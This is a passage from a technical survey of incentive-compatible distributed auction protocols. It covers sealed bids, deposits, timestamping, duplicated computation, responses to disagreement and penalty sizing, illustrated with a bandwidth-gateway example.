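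The participants also need a rule for openings that never arrive. In an asynchronous network, G1 cannot tell whether Z is slow or silent, however long it waits. If G1 closes the phase after T seconds, it has received the same messages whether Z sent nothing or sent an opening that takes more than T seconds to arrive, so it must treat Z the same way in both cases. *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (Alpos, Heimbach and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a synchronous network as necessary for a sealed-bid auction with a deadline.

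Even with a reliable deadline, the choice of rule affects who gains from a missing message. Suppose that Z's opening is missing.

| Rule | Outcome | What X and Y gain from Z's silence |
|---|---|---|
| Default report: count Z as bidding 50 | X and Y win and pay 50 each | 10 each |
| Exclusion: continue without Z | X and Y win and pay nothing | 60 each |
| Restart: everyone bids again | Depends on the new bids | A new bid, made after seeing some of the old ones |

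In an auction, a default report of zero has the same effect as excluding the bidder, and a higher default may win the bidder a unit it does not want. A reserve price of 50 is safer because it limits the fall in price without buying anything on Z's behalf. Restarting is reasonable if the network fails before anyone has opened a bid. Once bids have been opened, a bidder who dislikes the result could keep forcing restarts by staying silent.

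For the gateways, it seems best to set a reserve price and exclude any bidder that refuses to reveal its bid, with its deposit forfeited. The deposit also has to be larger than any bribe X and Y would offer Z to stay silent. Without a reserve, Z's silence would save X and Y 120 between them, so they could offer Z almost that much. With a reserve of 50, they would save only 20, so a deposit slightly above 20 is enough. X and Y could still bribe Z before it commits, but they would have to do so without having seen its bid.

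*Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) studies missing messages in games where the players talk among themselves instead of using a trusted mediator. If the talk never ends, either the rules assign each player a default move or each player leaves a kind of will with instructions for an executor. The will can discourage stalling by including a punishment that leaves everyone worse off than in the intended equilibrium.

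Abraham and colleagues also calculate how many more players their method needs when the network is asynchronous. Suppose up to k players may deviate to improve their own outcomes, and up to t others may deviate for unknown reasons. Replacing the mediator takes n > 3k + 3t players in a synchronous network, while their asynchronous method needs n > 4k + 4t. With k = t = 1, that means nine players instead of seven. If the players know the motives of the k self-interested deviators and can use a punishment, the asynchronous method needs eight players and the synchronous one needs six.

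### Four requirements for a sealed auction

On a blockchain, computers take turns as the proposer, which chooses what goes into the next block. The proposer can read the pending bids, leave out rival bids and add its own last. Alpos and colleagues list four properties an auction needs in this setting.

| Property | What it requires | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Before the deadline, nobody can learn the value of a bid, who made it or which auction it is for | A late bidder outbids the others only when the item is worth it, or bids almost nothing if there are no rivals |
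| Simultaneous release | The auction counts every honest bid that is on time and rejects late ones | The proposer leaves out all rival bids and wins for almost nothing |
| No free bid withdrawal | A bidder who withholds what would have been the winning bid pays for it | A bidder reads the others' openings and then decides whether to open its own |
| Participation efficiency | Losing costs almost nothing | Every loser pays a transaction fee, so fewer people take part and they bid differently |

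Their protocol works as follows.

1. The auctioneer registers the auction's number, item, start and end in a contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. At most n_A auctions can run at once.
2. Each bidder locks up a deposit, which covers all later auctions, and chooses a secret ρ. The contract adds C = Hash(ρ) to a public Merkle tree of deposits.
3. For each auction, the bidder computes a handle, h = Hash(ρ ‖ auction number). A deposit yields only one handle per auction, and nobody else can link the handles from different auctions.
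4. The bidder makes a commitment by hashing its bid together with C, and sends it anonymously to 2f + 1 timestampers, of whom at most f are dishonest. It attaches the handle and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the handle belongs to some deposit in the tree without revealing which.
5. Each timestamper signs the commitment and the time on its own clock. The median of these times counts as the time of the bid, and a missing timestamp counts as infinitely late.
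6. After the deadline, the bidder sends its opened bid and the timestamps to a committee. Each member publishes the best valid bid it has received.
7. The other computers on the network reject any block that leaves out the best of these published bids. One honest committee member is therefore enough to force the winning bid into the block.

The median prevents dishonest timestampers from making a bid look much earlier or later than it was. Suppose f = 1 and the deadline is noon. A bid reaches the two honest timestampers one and two seconds after noon, and the dishonest one signs 11:00. The median is one second after noon, so the bid is late. In general, f timestamps lie on each side of the median and at least f + 1 are honest, so the median is either an honest time or between two honest times.

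Only the winning bid goes on the blockchain, so losers pay no transaction fee. For the gateway auction, each committee member would have to publish its three highest bids, because the two highest bids win and the third sets the price.

As Alpos and colleagues describe it, the commitment relies on the randomness of C to hide the bid, but C is in the public tree. Anyone could discover the bid by hashing each plausible bid with each registered C until one matched, unless the bid contained something impossible to guess. Adding a fresh random string to the hash would fix this.

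### How a bidder loses the deposit

If X sends two commitments under one handle, a timestamper that sees both can submit them to the contract as proof, much like two conflicting signatures. The contract then flags the handle for cheating. Nobody knows yet that the handle belongs to X, but X loses its deposit when it next has to account for that auction.

The same rule also penalises a bidder who does not open its bid. To recover its deposit, X must account for every auction, either by opening its bid or by proving that it did not take part. X proves absence by committing to the message "no operation" under its handle for that auction. If X has already committed to a bid under that handle, this second commitment forfeits the deposit, so X must open the bid to get its money back. X can still enter two bids by paying two deposits, but it risks losing one of them whenever it leaves a bid unopened.

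A single deposit may have to cover many withheld bids. Alpos and colleagues prove that a bidder can obtain timestamps in up to 3n_A − 1 auctions before the contract suspends its deposit. They therefore require a deposit of at least (3n_A − 1)u, so that each withheld bid costs the bidder at least u. With n_A = 10 auctions at a time and the earlier example's penalty of u = 6, the minimum deposit is 29 × 6 = 174. They leave open how large u should be in practice.

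Participation cannot be entirely free, because a bidder could then submit a hidden bid, wait for the others to open theirs and withhold its own at no cost. Because the bid is hidden, the others cannot charge the bidder afterwards, so the bidder must put something at risk beforehand. With a reusable deposit, the bidder pays a registration fee only once, and the average fee per auction approaches zero as the number of auctions grows, although the bidder cannot use the deposit for anything else in the meantime.

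### How exact the deadline is

Let Δ be the largest difference between two honest participants' clocks, and Δ_g the longest time the anonymous network takes to deliver a message. Alpos and colleagues prove that an honest bid counts if its owner sends it at least Δ_g + Δ before the deadline, a margin that allows for a slow network and a timestamper whose clock is fast. A bid sent more than Δ after the deadline never counts, even if a cheat reaches the timestampers instantly when their clocks are slow.

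With Δ_g = 2 seconds and Δ = 0.1 seconds, a careful bidder must send its bid at least 2.1 seconds before noon, while a cheat may have until 0.1 seconds after noon. The cheat cannot read the sealed bids but can watch the market for up to 2.2 seconds longer. This small advantage matters only if prices move in that time.

The cryptography takes little of this time. On a laptop, the proof that a handle belongs to a deposit took 47 milliseconds to generate with 256 registered bidders and 159 milliseconds with more than four billion. The proof linking a handle to a particular auction took 13 milliseconds. Checking either proof took about a millisecond. Alpos and colleagues did not test the complete protocol over a network, and they acknowledge that no existing anonymous network combines strong anonymity, low delay and guaranteed delivery.

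If most timestampers colluded, they would control the median, so they could backdate a late bid and give its owner a last look. That is worse than keeping bids out of the auction, which the paper describes as the most harm they could do.

### Opening bids without the bidder's help

In Paradigm's leaderless auction, a bidder cannot refuse to reveal its bid, because the other participants can decrypt it. The auction has four rounds and 3f + 1 participants, at least 2f + 1 of whom are honest. Messages between participants arrive within a known time.

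1. Each participant encrypts and signs its bid and sends it to everyone. Any f + 1 participants together can decrypt it.
2. Each sends everyone a signed set of the bids that reached it on time.
3. Each passes on all the sets it has received, along with its share of the decryption key. A bid is valid if it appears in at least f + 1 sets, because at least one of those sets comes from an honest participant.
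4. Each signs the highest valid bid. A bid with f + 1 signatures can win.

With four participants and f = 1, a bidder who sends its bid on time to two honest participants can no longer withdraw it, because the bid will appear in two sets. If the bidder sends it to only one honest participant, the bid will be missing from the sets of the other two. The rules penalize a bidder whose bid is missing from f + 1 sets, so a bidder can't keep the option to withdraw without incurring the penalty.

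The penalty for refusing to reveal a bid must exceed the value of being able to refuse, but a network failure can make an honest participant appear to have refused. Paradigm suggests raising the penalty for repeat offenders. Participants with faster connections can still bid slightly later than others. Members of the public who bid through a participant have less protection, because that participant sees their bids unencrypted and can outbid them.

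Cryptobazaar hides the losing bids even after the auction. Bidders choose from a fixed list of prices and give a yes or no for each. If the prices are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, X's bid of 100 becomes 11111, Y's bid of 80 becomes 11110 and Z's bid of 60 becomes 11100. For each price, the protocol reveals only whether at least one bidder said yes. The highest price with a yes is the winning bid.

The protocol makes the bidders' messages cancel out when everyone says no. Suppose X, Y and Z choose the secret numbers 2, 3 and 5. Each adds the numbers of the bidders before it in the list and subtracts the numbers of those after it, which gives −8, −3 and 5. A bidder who says no multiplies this result by its own number. If all three say no, their messages are −16, −9 and 25, which add up to zero. A bidder who says yes multiplies by a random number instead, so the total is almost certainly not zero.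 The real protocol hides the numbers inside a group, as a Pedersen commitment does, and each bidder proves in zero knowledge that its messages are well formed.

The protocol depends on every participant finishing. If Y does not send its −9, the total is 9 even when nobody has said yes, so the others learn nothing. Novakovic and colleagues rely on penalties to deter this. The highest bidder must also come forward, because the protocol does not reveal who it is. If nobody does so in time, the next-highest bidder can claim the item. In the second-price version, the participants run the auction again without the winner to find the price. Several colluding bidders could keep the auction from ever ending by bidding the maximum and then staying silent.

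| | Alpos and colleagues | Leaderless auction | Cryptobazaar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be honest | Most timestampers, one committee member and most of the computers that approve blocks | More than two-thirds of the participants | At least two bidders, for privacy; the auctioneer need not be |
| What stays hidden before the deadline | The bid, the bidder's identity and which auction it is for | The participants' own bids | The bids |
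| What stays hidden afterwards | Bidders reveal their bids to the committee | Nothing | Losing bids, though the winner can work out the second-highest |
| If a bidder stops after committing | It loses its deposit, and the auction continues without its bid | The others decrypt its bid | The others cannot compute the result and must run the auction again |

Cryptobazaar is fast for the privacy it offers. An auction with 128 bidders and 1,024 possible prices took less than half a second. But to sell two units at the highest losing bid, the gateways would have to either run the protocol repeatedly or use a variant that reveals every bid but not who made it. With only three regular bidders, it would be easy to guess who made each bid.

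The leaderless auction would tolerate only one cheat among the five participants, three of whom are rival bidders. If bids can become public after the sale, commit-then-reveal suits the gateways better. They can broadcast both the commitments and the openings with Dolev and Strong's protocol, which works with any number of cheats, and use the deposits to deter anyone from staying silent.

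## Computing the outcome and responding to disagreement

After bidding closes, every process holds the same bids of 100, 80 and 60, and the next step is to compute the winners and payments. For two units of bandwidth, this takes a few lines of code. In larger sales it can take hours, so the participants may want to divide the work. But under VCG, X pays less if the group underestimates how well the others could have done without X, so X has an incentive to distort that part of the calculation.

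Parkes and Shneidman study this temptation in a setting where a centre receives every report directly and enforces the outcome, but leaves the participants to search for good allocations. They suggest allocations, and the centre picks the best suggestion for the whole group, then the best for the group with each participant left out in turn. The centre can check what any suggested allocation is worth, so nobody can exaggerate its total value. X can only hold back good suggestions or hinder the search.

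The temptation disappears if the designer drops the term max W and has the centre pay each participant the others' total reported value. Everyone then wants the group to find the best allocation, and Parkes and Shneidman prove that sharing the search is faithful. But the centre would have to pay 80 to X, 100 to Y and 180 to Z, a total of 360 for an allocation worth 180.

### Three ways to remove the temptation

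Parkes and Shneidman's partition principle keeps VCG payments but excludes X from the calculation that X has an incentive to distort. Whatever X does, the others must be able to find the best allocation without X, and the same must hold for every other participant. If X cannot influence max W, the usual VCG proof applies, and X does best by reporting its true value and helping find the best allocation for the whole group.

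The centre can keep the best allocation found so far for each problem on a public blackboard. Anyone can post an allocation, but the centre accepts only improvements, so X cannot replace a good solution with a bad one. The search without X continues until everyone except X reports that it is complete. In the gateway auction, G1 and G2 have a reason to search well because a higher max W raises the payments they receive.

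Another approach is to ask participants only about their own preferences. In an ascending auction for the two units, the sale ends when Z drops out at 60, and the centre never learns that X and Y would have paid 100 and 80. By the information-revelation principle, such a procedure is faithful if it implements a strategyproof rule and each participant's answers are consistent with some single type. This is because whatever X answers, it gets the same result as if it had reported some type to an ordinary centre, and under a strategyproof rule X cannot do better by reporting a false type.

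The centre must enforce this consistency by refusing inconsistent answers or excluding whoever gives them. X must not drop out and come back, or tell G2 that it has left at 70 while telling G1 that it is still bidding. For complicated sales, the centre can use methods companies use to allocate resources among their divisions. It announces prices, each participant replies with the bundle it would choose, and the centre adjusts the prices until it finds the best allocation.

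The redundancy principle lets participants do any part of the calculation, including the part that affects their own payments.

1. The participants report their types.
2. The designer divides the calculation into pieces.
3. At least two participants work on each piece.
4. If their answers differ, the centre does that piece itself and punishes whoever was wrong.

Suppose X and Y both calculate the value the others could have obtained without X. X answers 80 and Y answers 140. The centre finds that 140 is right and fines X more than the 60 it hoped to save. Since the fine exceeds any possible gain, X does best to compute honestly. X can then influence the outcome only through its report, and because the mechanism is strategyproof, X does best to report truthfully.

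The centre needs to find out who was wrong. If it fined both participants whenever they disagreed, X could threaten to answer 80 regardless, and Y could avoid the fine only by giving the same wrong answer. X and Y might also agree to answer 80, so Parkes and Shneidman suggest that the centre recalculate some pieces at random even when the answers match.

They also acknowledge that two of their assumptions are in tension. The centre shares out the work because computing is burdensome, yet the participants are supposed to do it willingly even when they have nothing to gain. Duplication probably addresses this best, because a participant who guesses instead of computing risks a fine.

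### Neighbours as checkers

If no centre can redo the work, participants can check each other. Shneidman and Parkes designed such a system for routing between the networks that make up the Internet. They started from a protocol by Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou, Sami and Shenker in which each network declares its cost of carrying a packet, and packets take the cheapest route. The sender pays each network along the way its declared cost plus the saving it brings. If a network's cost is 1, and the best route that avoids it would cost 3 more, it receives 4. These VCG payments reward honest cost declarations. However, each sender calculates its own bill, and nothing stops it from understating what it owes.

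Shneidman describes the full design in his thesis. Every neighbour of a network also acts as its checker. The network must forward each routing or price update it receives to all its checkers, which repeat its calculations. A trusted referee compares the results, and a trusted bank moves the money. The work has four phases:

1. The networks exchange their declared costs until they all have the same list.
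2. Each network builds a table of its cheapest routes.
3. Each network builds a table of what it owes for traffic to each destination.
4. The networks carry traffic, and the referee collects reports of the payments due.

At the end of each of the first three phases, the referee asks for hashes of the tables. If the hashes match, the referee starts the next phase. Otherwise, the networks repeat the phase they just finished. A network earns nothing until traffic flows, so it has no reason to cause a mismatch.

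Suppose network P has three neighbours, and the first sends it an update that increases P's bill. P could pass a false version to the other two. But the first neighbour is also one of P's checkers and knows what it sent, so its results will differ from those of the other two. Every update that reaches P comes from one of its checkers, so P cannot falsify one unnoticed, even though updates are unsigned. Checking between phases also simplifies the proof, because Shneidman can rule out profitable lies in each phase separately instead of considering every combination across phases.

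In the fourth phase, the referee imposes fines. If a network's payment report differs from a checker's copy, those who disagree pay slightly more than the discrepancy. Checkers also count the packets entering and leaving a network, so that it cannot drop traffic or pass off its own packets as someone else's.

This checking takes a lot of communication. Shneidman simulated the original and extended protocols on a 2002 map of about 8,900 networks. The median network processed 2.0 MB of messages under the original protocol and 9.5 MB under the extended one. The load on the best-connected network, which had 2,615 neighbours to check, rose from 49 MB to 4.9 GB. Limiting each network to 100 neighbours cut the heaviest load to 189 MB but made some routes longer.

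The design also assumes that routes and costs never change and that networks do not collude. If P's first neighbour agreed to use the false update too, all the hashes would match. Repeating a phase deters a rational network, but a broken one whose results never match could keep everyone from reaching the fourth phase.

### Spreading VCG over a network of decisions

Petcu and colleagues apply the partition principle to any problem in which participants must settle linked decisions, such as when to hold several meetings with overlapping guest lists. Their algorithm, M-DPOP, arranges the decisions in a tree. Starting from the leaves, each process sends its parent a table of the best total value its branch can achieve for each combination of choices further up. The process at the root then makes the best choice for its decision, and the processes below it choose in turn down the tree.

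To set the payments, the participants solve the problem again without each participant in turn, ignoring any messages from the one they have left out. Nobody needs to know everyone's values. If k* is the chosen solution and k₋ᵢ is the best solution without i, each other participant j tells the bank how much i's presence costs it,

vⱼ(k₋ᵢ) − vⱼ(k*),

and the bank charges i the sum. In one of Petcu and colleagues' examples, the chosen solution is worth 6, 6 and 3 to three participants. Without the first, the second would get 5 and the third would get 6. The second therefore reports −1 and the third reports 3, so the first pays 2.

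Nobody can verify these reports, because they concern private values. The second participant could add 10 to the first one's bill at no cost to itself. Petcu and colleagues exclude this by assuming that participants follow the protocol when they gain nothing by deviating. The assumption is more plausible if the money goes to an uninvolved bank. In the gateway auction it goes to the sellers, who would want to inflate any loss they were allowed to report. For the same reason, the bank cannot share its receipts equally among the participants, even though the payments consumed up to 35% of the total value in the meeting problems.

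Solving the problem from scratch without each participant in turn would be slow, so M-DPOP reuses tables from the first solution. But X, the excluded participant, could put false figures in a table that the others later use to calculate max W. The processes therefore reuse a table only if it comes from a branch in which X had no part.

This saves less when the decisions depend more closely on each other. With 100 participants scheduling meetings, M-DPOP sent nearly ten times fewer messages than a version that started afresh each time. Petcu and colleagues also simulated auctions of 50 items in which each bidder wanted three chosen at random. M-DPOP could reuse nearly all the earlier work with five bidders, but only about 20% with 40 bidders, whose bids overlapped much more.

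M-DPOP is a poor fit for the gateway auction because every bidder competes with every other. With 30 bidders, the largest table could have 2²⁹ entries, or more than 500 million, one for each combination of the other 29 bidders winning or losing. Only 436 of those combinations have two winners or fewer. Petcu and colleagues mention a later variant that leaves out impossible combinations.

### Several sellers in place of one auctioneer

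*A Distributed Auctioneer for Resource Allocation in Decentralized Systems* (Khan, Vilaça and colleagues, 2018) considers a problem much like that of the two gateways. In a community network, which its members build and run, those with Internet gateways (the providers) sell bandwidth to the others. Bidders send their bids to all the providers, whose processes run the auction together. Up to k of the m providers may collude. If all the providers submit the same result, an outside mechanism enforces it. Otherwise the run aborts, and everyone gets zero.

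The providers proceed as follows.

1. *Bid agreement*: They settle on one bid for each bidder, even if that bidder has sent different bids to different providers.
2. *Input validation*: Each provider broadcasts its list of agreed bids, and aborts if it sees a different list from anyone else.
3. *Duplicated tasks*: They divide the calculation into tasks and assign each one to at least k + 1 providers.
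4. *Data transfer*: Those who have completed a task send the result to everyone who needs it. A provider that receives two different results aborts.
5. *Common coin*: When the calculation needs a random number, they generate it together.

To agree on bids, the providers write each bid as a string of bits and run a separate consensus protocol for each bit. If a bidder sent every provider the same bid, the providers all agree on that bid. Suppose instead that a bidder X sends 100 to some providers and 70 to others. In binary these are 1100100 and 1000110, which differ in the second and sixth places. The providers may settle on either bit in each of those places, so the agreed bid could be 100 or 70, but also 102 or 68, which no provider received. X gains nothing by sending different bids, because the providers all use the same agreed bid and the rule is strategyproof.

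Duplicating tasks ensures that no coalition of k providers can control a result, because at least one honest provider works on every task. For example, suppose k is 1 and two providers compute the payment for X. If one sends a false payment, the other sends the correct one, and whoever receives both aborts.

To produce the common coin, each provider commits to a random number between 0 and 1 and then reveals it. The providers add the numbers and keep the part after the decimal point, so 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.2. The result is random if at least one provider honestly chooses its number at random. A provider that refuses to reveal its number, or reveals one that does not match its commitment, causes an abort.

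Dishonest providers therefore cannot change the outcome in their favour. They can only make an abort more likely, and they gain nothing from an abort. Khan and colleagues prove that the protocol is a k-resilient equilibrium, meaning no coalition of up to k providers can benefit by deviating together. This holds even if the coalition knows the order in which messages will arrive, so the protocol also works in an asynchronous network.

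The consensus protocol for the bits requires m > 2k, so G1 and G2 would need a third provider to tolerate even one cheat. The other steps only require more than k providers. If messages arrive within a known time and bidders sign their bids, the gateways could instead use Dolev and Strong's protocol to agree on the bids. Two providers should then be enough for k = 1, if both do the whole calculation.

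### A test on a community network

Khan and colleagues tested their software on Guifi.net, a community network that connected more than 28,000 locations. They used four machines, three in Barcelona and one in Taradell, and ran several virtual machines on each to represent up to eight providers. A single client generated all the bids and measured the time until every result came back. They ran each test 100 times and averaged the times.

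In one auction, both the providers and the buyers submitted bids. The calculation was mostly sorting, so each provider did all of it, and communication took up most of the time. Three providers took part for k = 1, five for k = 2 and eight for k = 3. Even with eight providers and 1,000 buyers, the auction took less than a second.

The other auction needed far more computation. Only the buyers submitted bids, and each had to get all its bandwidth from one provider. Finding the best allocation is then NP-hard, so Khan and colleagues used a method that finds a near-optimal one. All eight providers calculated the allocation, then split into groups of k + 1, each of which worked out the payments for some of the buyers. With k = 1 there were four groups, and the auction took about 100 seconds, compared with about 400 for a single trusted auctioneer. Setting k = 3 protected against larger coalitions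 but left only two groups, so the auction took longer than with k = 1.

The speed-up comes from working in parallel, which a trusted auctioneer with four processors could also do. Still, the tests show that duplicating tasks and comparing results need not make a demanding auction slow. They provide less evidence about disagreement, because Khan and colleagues report no runs with dishonest providers or conflicting bids.

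### Conflicting bids that are not random

The consensus protocol for the bits also requires that, for each bit, either all the providers outside the coalition received the same value or each received 0 or 1 with equal probability. Khan and colleagues consider this reasonable because they expect malicious bidders to behave arbitrarily, but arbitrary behaviour need not be random.

Suppose Z, whose bid sets the price, sends a bid of 60 to some providers and 75 to others, and tells G1 which providers received which bid. G1 earns 15 more if the providers settle on 75, so it has a motive to manipulate the agreement and information that the proof assumes it lacks. G1 might not succeed, but the proof no longer rules out that it could.

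Even bids chosen at random may not produce random bits. If a malicious bidder picks a whole number from 60 to 100 uniformly at random, 37 of the 41 possible bids are 64 or more, so the first of the seven bits is 1 about 90% of the time. All seven bits are fair if the bidder chooses uniformly from 0 to 127, but few bidders would have a reason to do that.

The most common conflict in practice would probably be a late bid. Suppose X honestly bids 100, but its message reaches only some providers before the deadline. The rest record a neutral bid, which excludes X. If they write this as 0000000, the agreed bid could be any of eight numbers. If it were 36, Y and Z would win at a price of 36, and the total value would fall from 180 to 140. Khan and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that an honest bidder's message always reaches every provider in time.

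The providers can avoid these problems by using Dolev and Strong's protocol to agree on whole signed bids instead of separate bits. They can then exclude any bidder who has signed two different bids, and a bid that reaches only one honest provider on time still counts.

### When the answers do not match

Participants who agree on the bids may still compute different outcomes, because a process may cheat or have a bug. They should decide in advance what to do about a mismatch. In the table, k is the number of processes that may collude.

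| Response | What it requires | What one faulty process costs in the gateway auction | Who can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | A comparison of the answers | The whole sale, worth 180 | Anyone who gains from a cancelled sale |
| Recalculation by a referee | A trusted referee who can do the calculation | A delay and the referee's work | A corrupt referee, or anyone who wants to cause delay |
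| Majority vote | At least 2k + 1 processes for each task | Nothing | A coalition with most of the votes |
| Exclusion and restart | A way to tell who was wrong | 120 in lost revenue, if the faulty process is a bidder's | Anyone who can make a rival look guilty |

Aborting the mechanism can deter deviation if every participant prefers some outcome to none. Shneidman and Parkes rely on this preference in their work on redundancy, where they end the mechanism at any mismatch. They concede that a single irrational or faulty participant can then destroy the value of the sale, and suggest that real systems will need more refined punishments.

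Even a rational participant may not mind an abort. Suppose all five processes compute the outcome. Z earns nothing whether or not the sale goes ahead, so it could demand money from X and Y for submitting the correct result. Khan and colleagues' design avoids this by leaving the computation to the providers, each of which would lose its revenue of 60 if the sale were aborted.

But a provider loses that revenue only if the abort is final. G1 has seen the bids, so after an abort it could approach X privately and ask for 90. If the auction restarts automatically, a provider that dislikes the result of the common coin can refuse to reveal its number and get another draw. The rules should therefore keep the bandwidth off the market after an abort, at least for the period that was on sale.

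A referee harms honest participants much less, since they lose only some time. Whoever was wrong should pay for the recalculation, or a competitor could keep the referee busy for free. The referee must also be able to do the calculation. In the first three phases, the referee in Shneidman's routing design only compares hashes, so it can detect a mismatch but not resolve it.

A majority vote handles a single fault best, but it needs more duplication. With eight providers and k = 1, each task needs three providers instead of two. That leaves two groups instead of four, so calculating the payments would take about twice as long. Voting is also dangerous when most of the voters share an interest. If all five processes vote in the gateway auction, the three bidders can outvote the two sellers and set the price at zero. X and Y could pay Z for its vote out of what they save. If only the two gateways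 vote and they disagree, there is no majority.

In Apt and colleagues' distributed policing, the participants exclude the culprit and start again. This gives X a reason to make Z look guilty, because the price falls to zero without Z. The participants can remove this motive by excluding Z's process from the computation but keeping Z's bid. Everyone already has the bid of 60, so X and Y still pay 60 each, and Z can pay a fine separately.

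For the gateway auction, having a referee recalculate the outcome seems the best response to disagreement. Both gateways compute the outcome from the agreed bids and compare answers. If the answers differ, a referee whom everyone accepted before the sale repeats the calculation, which is trivial for two units, and charges the gateway that was wrong. If the participants cannot agree on a referee, they should abort, because with only two gateways computing, neither a vote nor an exclusion can determine which answer is right.

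## Checking that honest participation is still the best choice

In the complete procedure, each bidder commits to one bid and opens it, both gateways compute the outcome from the same list, and a referee settles any disagreement. X will follow this procedure only if no other program for its process would earn it more.

To prove that honest participation is still X's best choice, it is enough to show that, whatever X's process does, X ends up with a result it could also have had by sending a single bid to an honest centre. The rule is strategyproof, so no single bid earns X more than the true one.

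### The proof in five steps

Suppose everyone else follows the protocol, and let X's process do anything at all.

1. *One report*: The broadcast protocol gives all the honest processes the same bid r from X, or the same verdict that X has made no valid bid.
2. *Independent reports*: The others' bids stay the same whatever X does.
3. *Correct computation*: The gateways apply the rule f to r and the other bids, even if X's process reports a different result.
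4. *Enforcement*: The gateways hand over only what this outcome gives X, and collect what X owes.
5. *Truth is best*: If X has made no valid bid, it earns nothing. Otherwise it earns what the bid r would have earned from an honest centre, and strategyproofness gives

u(f(r, θ₋ₓ); θₓ) ≤ u(f(θₓ, θ₋ₓ); θₓ).

A truthful bidder never loses money under the gateway rule, so the true bid is also at least as good as no bid.

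The first step turns equivocation into an ordinary false report. Geffner and Halpern (2019) observe in *Security in Asynchronous Interactive Systems* that nobody can distinguish a participant who lies about its input from an honest one who has that input. If X has to send everyone the same bid of 70, X behaves just like an honest bidder who values a unit at 70, and the payment rule already deals with false bids.

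Each of the first four steps prevents a deviation that would otherwise be profitable. Without consistency, X can bid 100 at one gateway and 70 at the other and earn 50 instead of 40. Without independence, it can pass on Z's bid as 10 and earn 90, or control a second bid under a false name. Without correct computation, it can reduce its own payment to zero and earn 100. Without enforcement, it can take the unit, refuse to pay, and also earn 100.

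The second step requires only that X cannot change the other bids, so it holds even if X can read them. Secrecy still matters if some other step might fail, because X could use what it reads to decide when to deviate.

Without VCG-type payments, it is hard to show that honest participation is the best choice. *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* (2013) considers protocols that still reach a valid decision when any one participant deviates. If such a protocol makes the most efficient decision, honesty is an equilibrium exactly when the payments belong to a distributed version of the Groves family.

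The same paper notes that this version does not generally make honesty a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. In the gateway auction, suppose Z's process breaks the protocol, finds out X's bid and always bids 1 less. If X bids its true value of 100, Z bids 99, and X wins at Y's price of 80 and earns 20. If X bids 1, Z bids 0, and X wins the second unit for nothing and earns 100. Bidding truthfully is no longer best for X, because Z's misconduct has broken the second step. The proof therefore establishes only an ex post Nash equilibrium, in which honesty is X's best choice as long as the others follow the protocol.

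### How large a penalty has to be

In practice, the first four steps may hold only most of the time. A witness may be offline, or the gateways may compare bids in only some of their sales. Let q be the chance that the others detect a deviation, prove it and exclude the cheat before the sale goes through. Let u_d be what the cheat gains if nobody notices, u_h what it would gain by being honest, and F the fine. As with random inspections of an auctioneer, honesty is at least as good as cheating if

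(1 − q)u_d − qF ≤ u_h.

For X's original attack, u_d is 50 and u_h is 40. Exclusion alone deters X if (1 − q) × 50 is at most 40, so q must be at least 0.2. If q is 0.1, X expects 45 from cheating before any fine, so F must be at least 50 to bring that down to 40.

More profitable deviations need much better detection or much larger fines.

| Deviation | X gains if nobody notices | Exclusion alone is enough from | Fine needed if q = 0.1 |
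|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | 50 | q = 0.20 | 50 |
| Altered forwarding | 90 | q = 0.56 | 410 |
| False computation | 100 | q = 0.60 | 500 |

If X doesn't tell Z about the sale, it leaves no evidence, so q is zero and no fine can deter it. The registry therefore has to announce the sale itself.

The fine needed to deter equivocation also depends on when the others detect it. If they convict X only after it has used both units, X keeps its 50 and the condition becomes u_d − qF ≤ u_h. At q = 0.1, the fine then has to be 100 instead of 50.

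These figures also depend on the values in the example, while an ex post equilibrium has to hold for all values. Suppose X's second unit is worth no more to it than the first. Equivocating then gives X at most two units, each at the price it would have paid for one, so u_d is at most twice u_h. Exclusion alone is therefore enough for all such values if q is at least one half. With q = 0.1 and values of up to 120, the fine that covers every case is 960. Better detection is probably cheaper than asking every bidder for a deposit of that size.

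Large fines also hurt honest participants if the procedure sometimes convicts the wrong one. Suppose an honest bidder has a 1% chance of being wrongly convicted. At q = 0.1, the fine for equivocating has to rise from 50 to 60, because honesty is now less profitable. Z, which expected to earn nothing, now loses 0.60 on average by taking part, so it will stay away, and without its bid the price falls to zero. Fines should therefore require proof that nobody can forge, such as two conflicting signed messages.

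The reasoning behind the formula goes back to at least 1968, when, according to *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), Becker formalised the idea that rational people obey a rule when the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit of breaking it. The paper also describes a study of daycare centres by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which parents came late more often after a fine for late pickups was introduced, because they treated the fine as a price for permission. A small fine can likewise increase rule-breaking in an auction if bidders would otherwise have felt bound by the rules.

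### Who pays for the checking

The formula takes q as given, but someone has to do the checking. Suppose the sale has a reserve price of 60, and Y must pay 1 to compare X's bids at the two gateways. Y earns 20 if it catches X equivocating and nothing if it misses the equivocation. Each gateway collects 60 whether or not Y catches X, so neither has a reason to pay for a check.

Y will check only if it thinks the chance that X is cheating is at least 1 in 20. X always cheats if Y never checks, but if Y always checks, X never cheats and Y wastes its money. In the only equilibrium, X cheats in 5% of sales and Y checks in 20% of them.

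Adding a fine of 50 does not reduce cheating if the money goes to a third party. Checking 10% of sales is now enough to deter X, so Y checks half as often, and X still cheats in 5% of sales. If the fine goes to Y, Y gains 70 by catching X, and the equilibrium rate of cheating falls to 1 in 70, or 1.4%. Hirvonen and Ranjbaran (2026), in *Designing Local Distributed Mechanisms*, similarly assume that anyone who reports a provable deviation receives enough to make reporting worthwhile. Rewarding Y is safe only if Y cannot fabricate evidence. The gateways could also appoint an inspector who commits to checking a fixed share of sales, whether or not checking seems worthwhile at the time.

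Sending messages also takes effort. Z expects to earn nothing from the auction, so if relaying the other bids takes any effort at all, Z is better off doing nothing. Distributed computing has a model for such participants called BAR, which stands for Byzantine, altruistic and rational. A BAR protocol has to work without relying on rational participants to make an effort that doesn't benefit them. In one technique, each process withholds its next message from any peer that still owes it one, so a process that skips its share of the work soon loses the service. This suits participants who deal with each other continually and want the service to go on. In a single auction, Z has little to lose, so paying participants a small fee for completing every phase would work better.

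In *An Economic Model of Consensus on Distributed Ledgers*, Halaburda, He and Li (2022) apply similar reasoning to blockchains. Instead of making the usual assumption that all computers outside the Byzantine group are honest, they ask whether those computers have an incentive to follow the consensus protocol.

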